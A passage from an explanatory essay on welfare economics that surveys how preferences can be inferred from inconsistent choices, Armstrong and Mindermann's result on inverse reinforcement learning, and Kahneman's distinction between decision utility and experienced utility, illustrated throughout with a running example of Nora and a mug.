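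The philosopher Lukas Beck defends the hypothetical version with the idea of *structural rationality*, which requires a person's attitudes to fit together, however she came to have them. He defines her purified preferences as those she would have if her attitudes met this standard while staying as close as possible to her actual ones. Suppose she intends to stay healthy, believes that this means choosing fruit over cake, and knows that the choice is up to her, but intends to take the cake. She would become consistent if she intended to take the fruit instead. Beck can define her purified preferences this way without assuming an inner agent or making any claim about how she reasons.

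Dropping the intention to stay healthy would also make her consistent, and it is just as small a change. Beck grants that such ties will be common and proposes to break them with widely shared knowledge about what is good for people, such as the knowledge that being healthy is usually good for them. On this account, purified preferences are evidence about welfare, so it makes sense to combine them with other evidence.

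*The precision fallacy* (Thoma 2026) gives an example of how bad the ties can get. Someone is comparing three flats. The small one has a medium commute and is close to nature, the medium one has a short commute and is far from nature, and the large one has a long commute and is in between. She prefers whichever flat is better on at least two of size, commute and closeness to nature. So she prefers the medium flat to the small one, the large flat to the medium one, and the small flat to the large one. Reversing any one of these preferences would make her ranking consistent, but each reversal puts a different flat at the top. If her wishes don't determine how much commuting extra space is worth, nothing about her makes one reversal better than the others.

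Thoma grants that rationality requires a person to settle on some ranking. But it is a fallacy to conclude that an economist can therefore measure that person's welfare by a precise ranking before she has settled on one. Economists who do this have to complete the ranking themselves, and Thoma suspects that they use their own values to do so. Writers on nudging tend to assume that people really want the healthier snack. The method of Bleichrodt and colleagues moves people towards a neutral attitude to risk. Either might be a good policy. But a planner who breaks ties in favour of health is no longer just serving people's own judgement. Beck's proposal has the same consequence, although Beck is at least open about where the extra evidence comes from.

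### Four conditions that conflict

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2022), in *Preference Purification in Behavioural Welfare Economics*, try to state exactly what economists assume when they move from choices to welfare. They identify four conditions, which they formalise in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices* (2026). In plain terms, these are:

- *Normative individualism*: x is better for a person than y only if there is at least one frame in which she would choose x over y, and it is certainly better if she would choose x in every frame.
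- *Normative context-independence*: what is better for her does not depend on the frame.
- *Consumer sovereignty*: in each frame, the option she chooses is the better one for her.
- *Choice context-independence*: she chooses the same option in every frame.

If someone makes the same choice in every frame, normative individualism implies that the option she chooses is better for her. This conclusion satisfies both normative context-independence, because the option is better for her in every frame, and consumer sovereignty, because she chooses it in every frame. Standard economics assumes that frames do not affect choices, so it never had to decide between these two conditions.

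Consumer sovereignty implies that $5 is better for Nora than the mug when she is choosing, and that the mug is better than $5 when she owns it. Normative context-independence rules this out. Normative individualism can't settle which is better for her, since she picks each in one of the frames. So an economist has to give up either the idea that Nora's choices are always right or the idea that a frame can't change what is good for her, and her choices don't show which idea to give up.

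Purification keeps normative context-independence and gives up consumer sovereignty. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev argue that it is hard to justify insisting on a stable ranking for people whose choices show no sign of one, and conclude that a general strategy for inferring true preferences "might be impossible". They call this an impossibility result. It shows that, when frames change people's choices, no one can derive a ranking from those choices without adding a value of their own. It does not show that purification always fails. An economist can still correct the mistake of someone who pays more than she needs to for identical electricity.

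Purifiers can also easily violate normative individualism. If Joe took the cake wherever it stood on the counter, an economist might still say that he would take the fruit with more self-control. That may be good advice, but it ranks fruit above cake for someone who never chooses fruit, so it is hard to see in what sense Joe is the judge of his own welfare.

Glenn Harrison and Don Ross are more explicit about what they add. Following Dennett's account of interpretation, they measure people's attitudes to risk with simple gambles in a laboratory, then use the results to judge whether the same people are buying the right insurance. They have in mind a consultant whose client has asked for advice, so she has agreed to have her choices overruled. As Lecouteux and Mitrouchev explain, Harrison and Ross present the laboratory results as the economist's starting assumption about the client, not as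 a discovery about her inner self. The method still requires fairly orderly answers in the laboratory, which many people don't give.

### Ranking only what choices agree on

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel avoid guessing what people would choose without errors. Their rule ranks x above y only if the person never chooses y when x is available. Applied to Nora, it gives the following results:

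| Sum of money | Nora as chooser | Nora as owner | Ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| $2 | takes the mug | keeps the mug | mug above $2 |
| $5 | takes the money | keeps the mug | none |
| $8 | takes the money | sells the mug | $8 above mug |

The rule leaves the mug unranked against any sum from $3 to just under $7. This does not mean Nora is indifferent. Under this rule, her friend can give her either the mug or the $5 without giving her the worse gift.

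The rule also never produces a cycle. Suppose it ranked stamp A above B, B above C and C above A. Then someone offered all three could not choose any of them, since one ranked above it would always be available. But the stamp collector must choose something. If she takes A, she has chosen it while C was available, so the rule no longer ranks C above A. It still ranks A above B and B above C, but leaves A and C unranked, because she takes C when only those two are on offer. An economist who uses the rule therefore can't assume that it ranks A above C whenever it ranks A above B and B above C.

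The rule in effect treats frames as voters and ranks two options only if the vote is unanimous. Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that, with three or more options, no method of combining voters' rankings into a single consistent ranking can meet a short list of reasonable conditions. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev point out that the same conditions make sense when the voters are one person in different frames. A purifier lets one voter, the person in a supposedly undistorted frame, decide the ranking, which violates Arrow's condition against dictators. Bernheim and Rangel's rule has no dictator, but it can leave some pairs of options unranked.

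Under the unanimity rule, a single contrary choice can remove a ranking. If Nora once takes $2 over the mug because she needs change for the bus, the rule no longer ranks the mug above $2. Observing her in more situations can remove rankings but never add them, so an economist who watched her for long enough might be left with almost none. Rankings are also missing where frames influence choices most, which is often where a government wants advice.

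Bernheim and Rangel therefore let the economist set some choices aside as mistakes before applying the rule. This can fill a gap in the ranking, but two economists using the same data and the same rule can then reach opposite rankings because they exclude different choices. An economist who thinks that owners exaggerate the loss of a mug will ignore Nora's refusal to sell and rank $5 above the mug. One who thinks that people can't appreciate a mug until they have held it will ignore her choice of the money and rank the mug above $5.

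Bernheim later proposed a stricter test, which Thoma sets out. A choice is a mistake only if the person relied on a description of her options that conflicts with information she has, and would otherwise have chosen something else. A tourist in London who steps into the road after looking the wrong way makes a mistake by this test, because she knows that British traffic drives on the left and would have waited if she had thought of it. Nora knows what a mug is and what $5 is, so neither of her choices counts as a mistake and the $5 stays unranked against the mug.

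The test makes exclusions rarer but still leaves some to the economist's judgement. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev ask what the test implies about drinking alcohol, given the medical evidence. If a drinker knows the risks but isn't thinking about them at the bar, one economist could say that she has misdescribed the drink to herself, and another that she has decided to enjoy the evening. The economist must also first decide which features of a situation count as frames, as with the dinner guest and the last apple.

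Sugden objects that Bernheim and Rangel are still purifying preferences. Once they have excluded mistakes, they count only the preferences that stay the same across frames, and he sees no reason why those should matter more than the rest. Thoma answers that welfare depends on the simpler desires behind a person's preferences, such as desires about price or taste. Each choice is one way of weighing these desires. If a person chooses the same thing in every frame, her desires probably favour it clearly. If her choices vary and she has made no mistake, her desires are probably too vague to rank the options, and the right description of her welfare doesn't rank them either.

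This is a good defence of the gaps, and it fits Nora well. It is less convincing about choices that agree, since people can make the same mistake in every frame. If someone always picks the option that makes her least happy, her choices all agree. Bernheim's test won't detect her mistake if it lies in how she decides rather than in what she believes about the options.

### Valuing opportunities instead

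In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden takes the more radical step of ranking only the sets of options open to people, not their outcomes. Under his *opportunity criterion*, a person is better off whenever she gains options without losing any. He also thinks economists should stop writing as if they were advising a benevolent planner and instead show each citizen that a set of rules is in her own interest. A citizen might know that store displays and moods affect what she buys and still want to decide for herself.

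The criterion does not require Nora to be consistent. If her friend offers her a choice between the mug and $5, she has more opportunity than if the friend hands her one of them, whatever she would choose and however the friend phrases the offer. She counts as responsible for her choices at different times even when they conflict. Of the four conditions, Sugden keeps consumer sovereignty and gives up normative context-independence, whereas purifiers do the opposite.

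The criterion is much less useful to a friend who has to choose one gift to send. A set containing only the mug and a set containing only $5 are both smaller than a set containing both, but neither includes the other, so the criterion does not rank them. Doctors treating unconscious patients face the same problem, as does anyone who has to act for a person who can't be asked.

The criterion also makes no allowance for mistaken choices. Lecouteux and Mitrouchev give the example of drug users who say they have lost control. They also doubt that the criterion can separate fair persuasion from manipulation. A baker who puts the best cakes in the window seems to be doing nothing wrong. A supermarket that pumps a scent through its aisles to change shoppers' moods seems more worrying, yet neither shop takes away any of the shopper's options. Sugden values markets as a way for people to cooperate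 for mutual benefit. That argument depends on shoppers not being cheated, so he needs some way to tell persuasion from manipulation.

Thoma thinks that Sugden's criticisms succeed against anyone who claims to find a complete and consistent ranking inside an inconsistent person, but not against Bernheim and Rangel, so they don't justify giving up on ranking outcomes altogether. That seems right, and the table for Nora shows why it matters. Her friend can be fairly confident that $8 would be better for Nora than the mug, and a method that can't support even this conclusion discards useful information.

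Thoma leaves Sugden one possible objection, which is that Bernheim and Rangel still overrule people who choose the wrong means to their own ends. Economists usually object to overruling people's choice of ends, even when those people may be wrong. If they object out of respect for people's right to run their own lives, it is not obvious why that respect shouldn't also cover the choice of means.

Lecouteux and Mitrouchev look for a position in between, which they call *consumer autonomy*. In their view, a person's choice settles what is better for her only if she knows about the irrelevant features influencing it. A shopper who doesn't know that the scent is affecting her does not meet this condition. They add that she must also accept the influence, because someone can knowingly give in to a craving while wishing she wouldn't. They want economists to spend less effort reconstructing what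 people would have chosen and more telling them what is affecting their choices.

The economist still has to decide which features are irrelevant enough to need disclosing. But the person can reject that decision once she hears about it, which she can't do if an economist corrects her choices without telling her. The proposal is easiest to follow for someone who can talk to the person choosing. Nora's friend could tell her about the experiments with mugs, show her that she has given two different answers and ask again. If she then says that she only wanted to keep the mug because it was already hers, the friend has good reason to give her the $5. If she is happy with both answers, like the student who wouldn't change his mind about the bets, the friend still has no ranking to rely on and would do better to let her choose.

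## Why behaviour alone cannot separate preferences from biases

Nora may value her mug at $3 and have an exaggerated fear of losing it, or she may value it at $7 and appreciate things she has never owned too little. Armstrong and Mindermann (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that no amount of watching someone's choices, even over a whole lifetime, is enough by itself to work out which are mistakes.

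Their result concerns *inverse reinforcement learning*, a branch of machine learning in which a program infers what someone wants from what they do. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a numerical score and the program learns to do whatever earns a high one. The inverse method is useful when nobody knows how to write down the right score. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, describe how researchers applied it to 110 million Google Maps trips to learn how travellers weigh traffic, distance, hills, safety and scenery. The quality of the recommended routes rose by 16 to 24 percent.

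A program of this kind needs some assumption about how wants lead to choices. The usual one is *noisy rationality*, in which people choose better options more often and their mistakes are random. The probability of choosing an option worth R is proportional to e^(βR), where a higher β means fewer mistakes. This may be good enough for drivers, but Nora's mistakes, if she makes any, are not random. Suppose the program's data are her choices between a mug and sums from $0 to $10, made equally often as an owner and as a chooser, with no record of which. Between $3 and $7 she ends up with the mug half the time. The program will estimate that the mug is worth about $5 to her and that she makes random mistakes fairly often, and both estimates are probably wrong.

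### Any wants can fit any behaviour

Armstrong and Mindermann divide the explanation of behaviour into two parts. A *reward function* R represents what someone wants by giving every action in every situation a score between −1 and 1. A *planner* p is the process, possibly a biased one, that turns the reward function into a *policy* π, which specifies what the person does in every situation. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with a policy if p(R) = π, meaning that someone with those wants and that way of acting on them would do exactly what the person does.

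Their first theorem is that for any policy π and any reward function R, there is a planner that makes the two compatible. To prove it, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it starts from, so that p(R) = π for every R. Nora's behaviour is therefore compatible with wanting the mug, with wanting the money, and with wanting above all to be cold and hungry, provided that her planner is bad enough at getting her what she wants. Although nobody would seriously propose such a planner, her behaviour gives no reason to reject it, since it predicts everything she does.

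Watching Nora for longer would not help, because the theorem already assumes that the observer knows her entire policy, including what she would do in situations that never arise. Suppose an observer starts out thinking the $3 reading of the mug is four times as likely as the $7 reading. Both readings predict every choice she makes, so after years of watching, the observer should still think the $3 reading is four times as likely.

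This problem is worse than an older one in the same field, which is that several reward functions can fit even a perfectly rational person's behaviour. For instance, an observer could add a bonus when the person arrives somewhere and subtract it when she leaves. If the bonus allows for how much she discounts the future, the two cancel out and her decisions don't change. Rawat and Rust explain that watching a rational person in two sufficiently different environments can remove this ambiguity, except for a constant added to every reward. But this works only because the observer knows how a rational person would respond to the change. An observer who doesn't know the planner can always explain the new behaviour by revising the planner instead.

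A machine that guessed the wrong reward function could do a lot of harm. The *regret* of a course of action is how much less total reward it earns than the best possible course of action. Armstrong and Mindermann use a bound that Tom Everitt and colleagues proved to show that, whatever the machine does, there is some reward function for which its regret is at least half of the largest regret possible.

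To see why, suppose R is the reward function with the widest gap between its best and worst policies. The best policy for R is the worst for its negative, −R, and vice versa. Whatever the machine does falls between these extremes, so its regrets under R and −R add up to the whole gap, and at least one of them must be at least half the gap. If Nora's friend had no idea whether she loved mugs and hated money or the reverse, the safest policy would be to choose the gift by tossing a coin, which on average has half the regret of sending the wrong gift.

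This is a worst case for a machine that treats every reward function as plausible. Anyone with even modest views about what people tend to want should be much better at telling preferences from biases.

### Preferring the simplest explanation

Scientists usually choose among the many theories that fit any set of observations by preferring simple ones, a rule known as Occam's razor. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this rule does not exclude a planner that produces Nora's behaviour whatever she wants, even though such a planner looks contrived.

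They measure the complexity of a planner and reward function by the length of the shortest computer program that produces both. Three "degenerate" pairs turn out to be very simple by this measure:

| Pair | Reward function | Planner | What it implies about Nora |
|---|---|---|---|
| Indifferent | 0 for everything | Produces π whatever the reward function | She wants nothing and acts anyway |
| Greedy | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the highest immediate reward | She wants exactly what she does and never makes a mistake |
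| Anti-greedy | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Picks the lowest immediate reward | She dislikes everything she does and always does it |

The argument that these pairs are simple has two steps. First, any program that produces a compatible pair can also produce the policy by applying the planner to the reward function. Second, a program that produces the policy needs only a few more lines to produce any of the three degenerate pairs. So if K(x) is the length of the shortest program that produces x, and c is a small constant, then K(degenerate pair) ≤ K(p, R) + c for every compatible pair (p, R), including the one that describes Nora correctly.

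A fourth, more worrying alternative reverses both the planner and the reward function. Let −p be the planner that treats any reward function as p would treat its negative. Then (−p)(−R) = p(R) = π, so if a sensible planner p and reward function R fit Nora's behaviour, −p and −R fit it too. The two pairs are about equally complex, because the reversal adds only a couple of minus signs. In the reversed account, Nora is like the person who always picks the option that makes her least happy. A machine that served −R would try to bring about whatever she least wanted.

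These proofs depend on the programming language, since a step that takes one line in one language may take thousands in another. Someone could design a language in which the sensible pair takes one character to write and every other pair takes an enormously long program. Armstrong and Mindermann therefore prove their results for "reasonable" languages, meaning those in which the steps above are short. There is no agreed definition of a reasonable language, but the steps are short in any ordinary one.

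Changing the measure of simplicity doesn't help much either. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule out the indifferent pair, because it runs about as fast as the policy itself. Requiring the planner and the reward function to be equally complex would exclude all three degenerate pairs, but it would probably allow others that divide the complexity more evenly and make no more sense.

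Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture, but do not prove, that the sensible pair is more complex than the degenerate ones. It could still be the simplest of all, with the others only slightly more complex. They give several arguments for the conjecture. One is that a sensible account of someone has to specify how strong each of her biases is, such as how far an irrelevant number moves the price she will pay for chocolate and for wine. The degenerate pairs contain no such information. Another is that people have been trying for thousands of years to find a simple way of telling wants from mistakes, and they haven't found one.

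Neither argument is very strong. The first shows that the sensible pair is complicated, but Nora's behaviour is complicated too. If her brain contains something like wants and a process for acting on them, the shortest program that reproduces her behaviour might contain them as well. The second is weak because physicists also have no complete theory of the world, and few of them think Occam's razor is the reason.

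A better argument is that people who know about the same behaviour disagree about which parts of it are irrational. Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found such disagreement about the choices in the Allais paradox, and some participants changed their minds about what was rational after hearing an argument. A judgement about someone's biases therefore seems to contain information about the person judging, which an observer could not get from the behaviour being judged. But one side in these disagreements may just be wrong.

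The reversed pair is a problem even if the conjecture is false. In physics, two theories that differ only by minus signs that cancel out make the same predictions, so it doesn't matter which one a physicist uses. But a machine that acts for Nora uses the reward function without the planner, so the minus sign no longer cancels. The sensible pair might still be a few characters shorter, but that would be a small difference on which to decide whether to help her or harm her, and another programming language could reverse it.

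### Three readings of the mug

It takes very little to rule out these absurd pairs. Anyone who assumes that people want something, sometimes make mistakes, and usually do better than chance at getting what they want has already excluded all four. Those assumptions don't settle what the mug is worth to Nora, because at least three reasonable readings survive them:

| What the mug is worth to her | How she chooses | Better gift | Should she sell her own mug for $5? |
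|---|---|---|---|
| $3 | Exaggerates losses | $5 | Yes |
| $7 | Undervalues things she doesn't own | Mug | No |
| $3, plus $4 for keeping one that is already hers | Makes no mistake | $5 | No |

On the third reading, owning the mug really makes it worth more to her, perhaps because she would miss it. The extra $4 has to be the value of not giving up something she already has. If ownership by itself made the mug worth $7, a perfectly rational chooser would foresee this and choose the mug over $5, which Nora doesn't do.

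Each reading fits all her choices, but each leads to different advice. To choose between them, an observer needs an assumption about what counts as a want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call this a *normative assumption*, and an observer cannot derive it from behaviour. One example is "reluctance to part with things is a bias", and another is "people who own a thing know best what it is worth to them".

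Armstrong and Mindermann compare their result to David Hume's argument that no description of how things are implies how they ought to be. The comparison is not exact, because what Nora wants seems to be a fact about her, and evidence other than her behaviour might reveal it.

### Brains, words and other people

Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice playing poker against Bob. She holds two kings, which make a full house with the shared cards. Bob can beat her only if he holds the two remaining tens, which is unlikely, but he has been playing very confidently. Alice calls instead of folding. Perhaps she wants to win money and judges her chances by the odds. Or perhaps she is attracted to Bob, wants to flatter him by losing, and judges her chances by his confidence. The two reward functions are exact opposites in this hand, but both lead her to call.

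Someone who could read Alice's decision procedure could tell these apart. In one version, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. Knowledge of mechanisms can therefore help, and the theorem doesn't rule this out because it is only about behaviour. But someone reading the procedure has to know which part represents the chance of winning. Variable names make this clear in a computer program, but neurons don't come with such labels.

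Even a brain with labels might not be enough to separate Nora's preferences from her biases. Suppose a scan showed that the thought of selling her mug set off something like fear. The fear could be distorting her choice, as in the first reading of the mug, or it could be part of what makes selling bad for her, as in the third. The scan fits both readings, so a neuroscientist would need a normative assumption to decide between them.

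Asking Nora what she wants does not solve the problem, because talking is also behaviour. Her policy includes everything she would say in reply to any question, so the theorem covers her words too. Under the indifferent pair, for instance, she says "I'd rather have the mug" for the same reason she does everything else, and that reason has nothing to do with wanting the mug. To count her words as evidence of what she wants, an observer must assume that people mostly mean what they say and mostly know what they want.

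That is a good assumption, and everyday life would be impossible without it. But it needs exceptions, because what people say about their values can depend on the order of the questions. The student with the two bets stood by both of his conflicting answers. An observer who relies on stated wishes has to decide which statements count, and what people say about that may conflict too.

Shared human psychology is more promising. People constantly judge what others want and when they are being irrational, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that their theorem applies to human observers as much as to machines, so people who agree must share normative assumptions. An interpreter who follows the principle of humanity relies on some of these when they assume that Nora's mind works much like their own. A machine's assumptions will probably have to come from shared human psychology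 too.

But the agreement has limits. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a study in which Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. Economists also disagree about the mugs.

Some researchers hope to avoid such judgements by treating biases as efficient shortcuts for creatures with limited time and brainpower, in the kind of environment where humans evolved. A planner would then be whatever works best within those limits. Armstrong and Mindermann think this would be extremely hard to do. They also object that it assumes people want roughly what natural selection favoured, which isn't true of people who use contraception.

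So each of these sources can inform only someone who already has a view about what it is evidence of. Some assumptions are still better than others, and it would be strange to doubt that the boy who gave too little change for the lemonade had made a mistake. But the assumptions nearly everyone accepts settle only easy cases like his, not cases like the mug.

### Programs that allow for biases

In the mid-2010s, before Armstrong and Mindermann's paper, Owain Evans, Andreas Stuhlmüller and Noah Goodman built biases into inverse reinforcement learning. They allowed for people who plan only a few steps ahead or give extra weight to the present. Their method estimates a person's biases and preferences together, and it avoids the theorem by considering only a few planners.

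A program of this kind would attribute the switch from fruit to chocolate in the Amsterdam snack orders to the extra weight people give the present, and might infer that they really preferred fruit. It could infer this only because a programmer had listed that extra weight as a bias. Read and van Leeuwen themselves favour chocolate as the real preference.

In 2019, Rohin Shah and colleagues tried to learn the planner from data instead of specifying it by hand. One version used tasks with known reward functions, so that the program could compare people's actions with the best ones. Another started with a nearly rational planner and adjusted it to fit the behaviour. The first relies on known rewards and the second on a starting assumption that people are nearly rational, neither of which behaviour alone can provide. Shah and colleagues concluded that the approach faced significant practical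 challenges, according to *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024).

*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) accepts Armstrong and Mindermann's result and takes up the first of these ideas. It proposes training a program on tasks with known rewards, so that it learns to infer rewards from behaviour without describing a planner. This seems sensible for tasks such as solving a maze, where everyone agrees on the goal. It would be harder to use for mugs, because someone would first have to know what a mug was worth to the people in the training data.

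### How accurate the model of a person must be

No model of human behaviour will ever be exactly right, so it matters whether a nearly correct model leads to nearly correct conclusions about what people want. Skalse and Abate studied the standard models, including noisy rationality, and found that it sometimes doesn't. If the observer is even slightly wrong about how much a person discounts the future, the inferred reward function may not be close to the true one. On a scale where the greatest possible distance is 1, the error can reach 0.5, which means the two reward functions have almost nothing to do with each other.

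The cause is roughly the bonus described earlier, which the observer adds when a person arrives somewhere and subtracts when she leaves. The bonus cancels out at one discount rate, but a small part of it remains at any other. Since the bonus has no size limit, that part can outweigh everything the person cares about.

These are worst cases, but Skalse and Abate cite experiments by Chan and colleagues in which more accurate models of people led to smaller errors. Most standard models also assume that people discount the future at a constant rate. In *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting*, Skalse and Abate instead analyse people who give extra weight to the present, and again find that behaviour only partly determines the reward function.

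*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) has a more encouraging result. The person's behaviour can depart from the assumed model, as long as a noisily rational person with slightly different wants would behave the same way. For example, if the observer is wrong only about β, the person's shortfall from ideal behaviour grows with the square of the mismatch, so a small mismatch produces a very small shortfall. This would cover many harmless errors, but not Nora's case, because no single value for the mug explains both of her choices.

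A model that fits someone's choices well may still be wrong about her preferences. Suppose someone drinks tea on three mornings out of four and coffee on the fourth. An observer can score each drink by the logarithm of how often she chooses it, which gives about −0.29 for tea and −1.39 for coffee. With β set to 1, the formula for noisy rationality then gives probabilities of exactly three quarters for tea and one quarter for coffee. Rawat and Rust explain that this kind of scoring can fit any observed behaviour, even when each decision affects later ones, but the scores need not be her true rewards. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) notes that its method always recovers some well-defined reward, but that this may not be the reward people are pursuing if they are not noisily rational.

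Programs can also confuse what people want for its own sake with what they want as a means to something else. Nora might take the $5 only because she needs bus fare. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) constructs an example in which a program that confuses the two even slightly pursues a policy that serves the person's real goals very badly. People's beliefs are also hard to infer, as Sam's wasabi illustrates. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) studies how much uncertainty about an agent's beliefs remains after observing its behaviour.

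Separating preferences from mistakes is more feasible when the mistake concerns a fact. *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) considers someone who rates a machine's work and fails to notice a security flaw in its code. Given what she believed when she rated it, the machine can sometimes still infer what she wants. Economists do much the same when they correct for false beliefs about the odds of a bet.

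Researchers are now applying similar methods to language models, which often learn from people's judgements about which of two answers is better. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) argues that a single fixed β is inadequate for these judgements because people's biases are systematic. It proposes changing β when there are signs of bias, and reports that this improves what the model learns even when the detection is imperfect. Someone still has to decide what counts as a bias. Few people would object to calling a taste for longer answers a bias if it persisted when the extra length added nothing, but a taste for politeness would be harder to classify.

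### People who are still learning

Most of these methods treat a person's way of choosing as fixed. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (Abdel Sadek, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) instead considers someone still finding out what she likes, such as a viewer trying different kinds of film. What an observer can infer depends on how she learns.

If an observer assumes only that a person's choices become, on average, about as good as always picking her favourite, the observer can identify the favourite but cannot reliably work out how much she values the alternatives. For example, she may settle on thrillers and never reveal whether she prefers comedies to westerns. If she is noisily rational and her estimates of what she likes become accurate, the observer can recover the relative values of all the options, because she will still occasionally choose something other than her favourite,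 and will pick her second favourite more often than her third.

*From Observation to Intervention* (Biechy, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves a result closer to Armstrong and Mindermann's. It models a user who repeatedly chooses among options with unknown chances of success and learns from the outcomes. A biased user misperceives some outcomes, and an observer who sees only her choices tries to tell whether she is biased.

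Suppose a town has two restaurants, which serve a good meal 80 percent and 50 percent of the time. A diner who fails to notice half of her good meals will notice one on only 40 percent of visits to the first and 25 percent of visits to the second. She will behave exactly like an unbiased diner in a town where the restaurants really are that bad. Biechy and colleagues prove that an observer who sees only where she eats can't do better than guessing which of the two diners she is, however long they watch. An observer who could also taste the food would be better able to tell them apart.

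They also show that an observer can sometimes do better by intervening. Suppose the diner's bias is instead a confirmation bias, so that the surer she is that a restaurant is good, the more she discounts bad meals there. The observer can then give her a long run of bad meals at her favourite restaurant. An unbiased diner will eventually go elsewhere, but one with a strong enough bias will keep coming back. With a long enough run, the observer can tell the two diners apart as reliably as they like. The test can fail for the first kind of bias, and nobody has yet shown whether watching alone could detect the second.

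The test requires ruining someone's dinners to find out what she wants, which is undesirable in itself. It also works only because the model contains just two types of diner, both of whom care only about the quality of the food. In a real town, a regular who returned after ten bad meals might have a confirmation bias, or she might be fond of the owner.

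## Decision, experienced, remembered and predicted utility

A record of how much a diner enjoyed each meal might show whether she misjudges her meals, but her choice of restaurant may not. In *Back to Bentham?*, Kahneman, Wakker and Sarin (1997) argued that researchers can measure how experiences feel and that people do not always choose what feels best.

Their opening example is a man with severe amnesia who owns two toasters. One works normally, and the other gives him an electric shock when he takes out the toast. He gasps and pulls his hand away, but by the next morning he has forgotten the shock, so he is indifferent between the toasters.

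An economist who relied on his choices would conclude that the two toasters were equally good for him. His choices are consistent, so someone trying to correct inconsistencies in his preferences would find none, and observing more of his choices would not help. But anyone who saw him gasp would give him the working toaster.

### Two meanings of utility

Kahneman and colleagues distinguish *decision utility*, the weight an outcome has in a person's choices, from *experienced utility*, which is how good or bad the outcome feels. The two toasters have the same decision utility for the man but different experienced utilities.

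Experienced utility is the older idea. In the eighteenth century, Jeremy Bentham used "utility" to mean a thing's tendency to produce pleasure or prevent pain. He held that pleasure and pain explain what people do and determine what they ought to do. In 1871, William Stanley Jevons built a theory of economic behaviour on this idea (Palacio-Vera, 2025, *The emergence of the conception of rationality in mainstream economics*). According to Bruni and Sugden (2007), in *The road not taken*, economics drew on psychological theories and experiments until Pareto turned economists towards the order of people's preferences.

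In the 1940s and 1950s, economists worked out which consistency conditions guarantee that a person has a utility function. Rizzo and Whitman (2024), in *Why Kahneman matters*, argue that economists wanted these conditions for building models and only later treated them as standards people ought to meet.

Economists left experienced utility out partly because they doubted that anyone could measure pleasure, and partly because they thought nobody needed to. They reasoned that a rational person who wants pleasure will choose whatever gives her the most, so her choices are enough to show what that is. The man with the toasters is a counterexample, and Kahneman and colleagues thought that ordinary people are more like him than economists assume.

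A person can report how something feels at the time, judge it afterwards or try to predict it. Kahneman and colleagues therefore use several further terms, which apply to the man as follows:

| Kind of utility | What it is | The faulty toaster compared with the working one |
|---|---|---|
| Decision | The weight an outcome has in his choices | The same |
| Predicted | How good or bad he expects an outcome to feel | The same, since he doesn't expect a shock |
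| Instant | How good or bad a moment feels while it is happening | Much lower during the shock |
| Remembered | How good or bad he later judges a past episode to have been | The same by next morning |
| Total | The value of the episode, obtained by adding up its moments | Lower |

Nobody feels or reports total utility. An observer calculates it from a record of instant utility, using rules about how to value an episode.

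The man's expectations, memories and choices agree, and all leave out the shock. In other people they can differ. Someone may expect to enjoy a party more than visiting a friend in hospital, and visit the friend anyway. People with normal memories also make poor predictions. In two experiments by Kahneman and Snell, participants repeatedly ate ice cream or low-fat yogurt, or listened to music, for a week. They failed to predict how their liking would change.

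People make errors partly because they judge a lasting state by the change that leads to it. Most people overestimate how miserable paraplegics are, perhaps because they imagine becoming paraplegic rather than living that way for years. Kahneman and colleagues suggest that people sometimes judge a sale in the same way, by the pain of giving something up. If so, Nora's price of $7 may reflect how she expects to feel when she hands over the mug, and be poor evidence of how she would feel on the many mornings afterwards.

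### Measuring how a moment feels

In 1881, the economist Francis Edgeworth imagined a machine that would continuously record a person's pleasure as a curve. The area between the curve and the zero line would be her happiness over the period. Psychologists have since found simpler methods. People watching short films moved a sliding knob to show how they felt, and people holding a hand in cold water rated their pain continuously from 0 to 14. In other studies, a beeper prompted people to record their experiences during ordinary days. Facial expressions and bodily signs of stress provide a partial check on these reports.

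The loudness of a noise is a private experience, as feelings are, and psychologists measure it by asking people to rate sounds of known intensity. The ratings follow similar patterns in different people, as do ratings of the pleasure of drinking sugar solutions and the pain of electric shocks. These patterns are a reason to doubt the usual objection that feelings can't be measured because they are private.

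In a study of colonoscopies (examinations of the bowel with a flexible camera), doctors' ratings of their patients' discomfort correlated at 0.67 with the patients' own ratings. This suggests that doctors and patients largely agreed about who had suffered most, but they may not have meant the same thing by a given rating, because the correlation would be the same if the doctors had halved all their ratings.

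*Adjusting for Scale-Use Heterogeneity in Self-Reported Well-Being* reports a more direct test, in which about 3,350 people answered questions designed to have the same objective answer for everyone. They used the scales in substantially different ways. These differences matter most for comparisons between people, because comparing one person's episodes requires only that she use the scale the same way each time.

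The scale also needs a zero. Kahneman and colleagues compare pleasure and pain to hot and cold, which meet at a point that is neither. If someone puts one hand in warm water and the other in warmer water, both hands eventually feel neither hot nor cold. So different temperatures can feel neutral, but Kahneman and colleagues treat the neutral feeling itself as constant.

One number may not be enough to describe each moment. Kahneman (1999), in *Objective happiness*, accepted that pleasure alone was too narrow a measure and proposed rating each moment from bad to good. He knew that good and bad feelings seem to come from separate systems that can be active together, but still thought a single rating useful. Mitrouchev (2023), in *From Decision Utility to Experienced Utility*, doubts that experiments alone could show how a person's pleasure in eating chocolate compares with the sadness they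 feel at the same time. A narrow question can also miss part of what someone feels. Read (2024), in *Back to Kahneman*, points out that colonoscopy patients who rated their pain may also have felt fear, hope or curiosity.

### Adding up an episode

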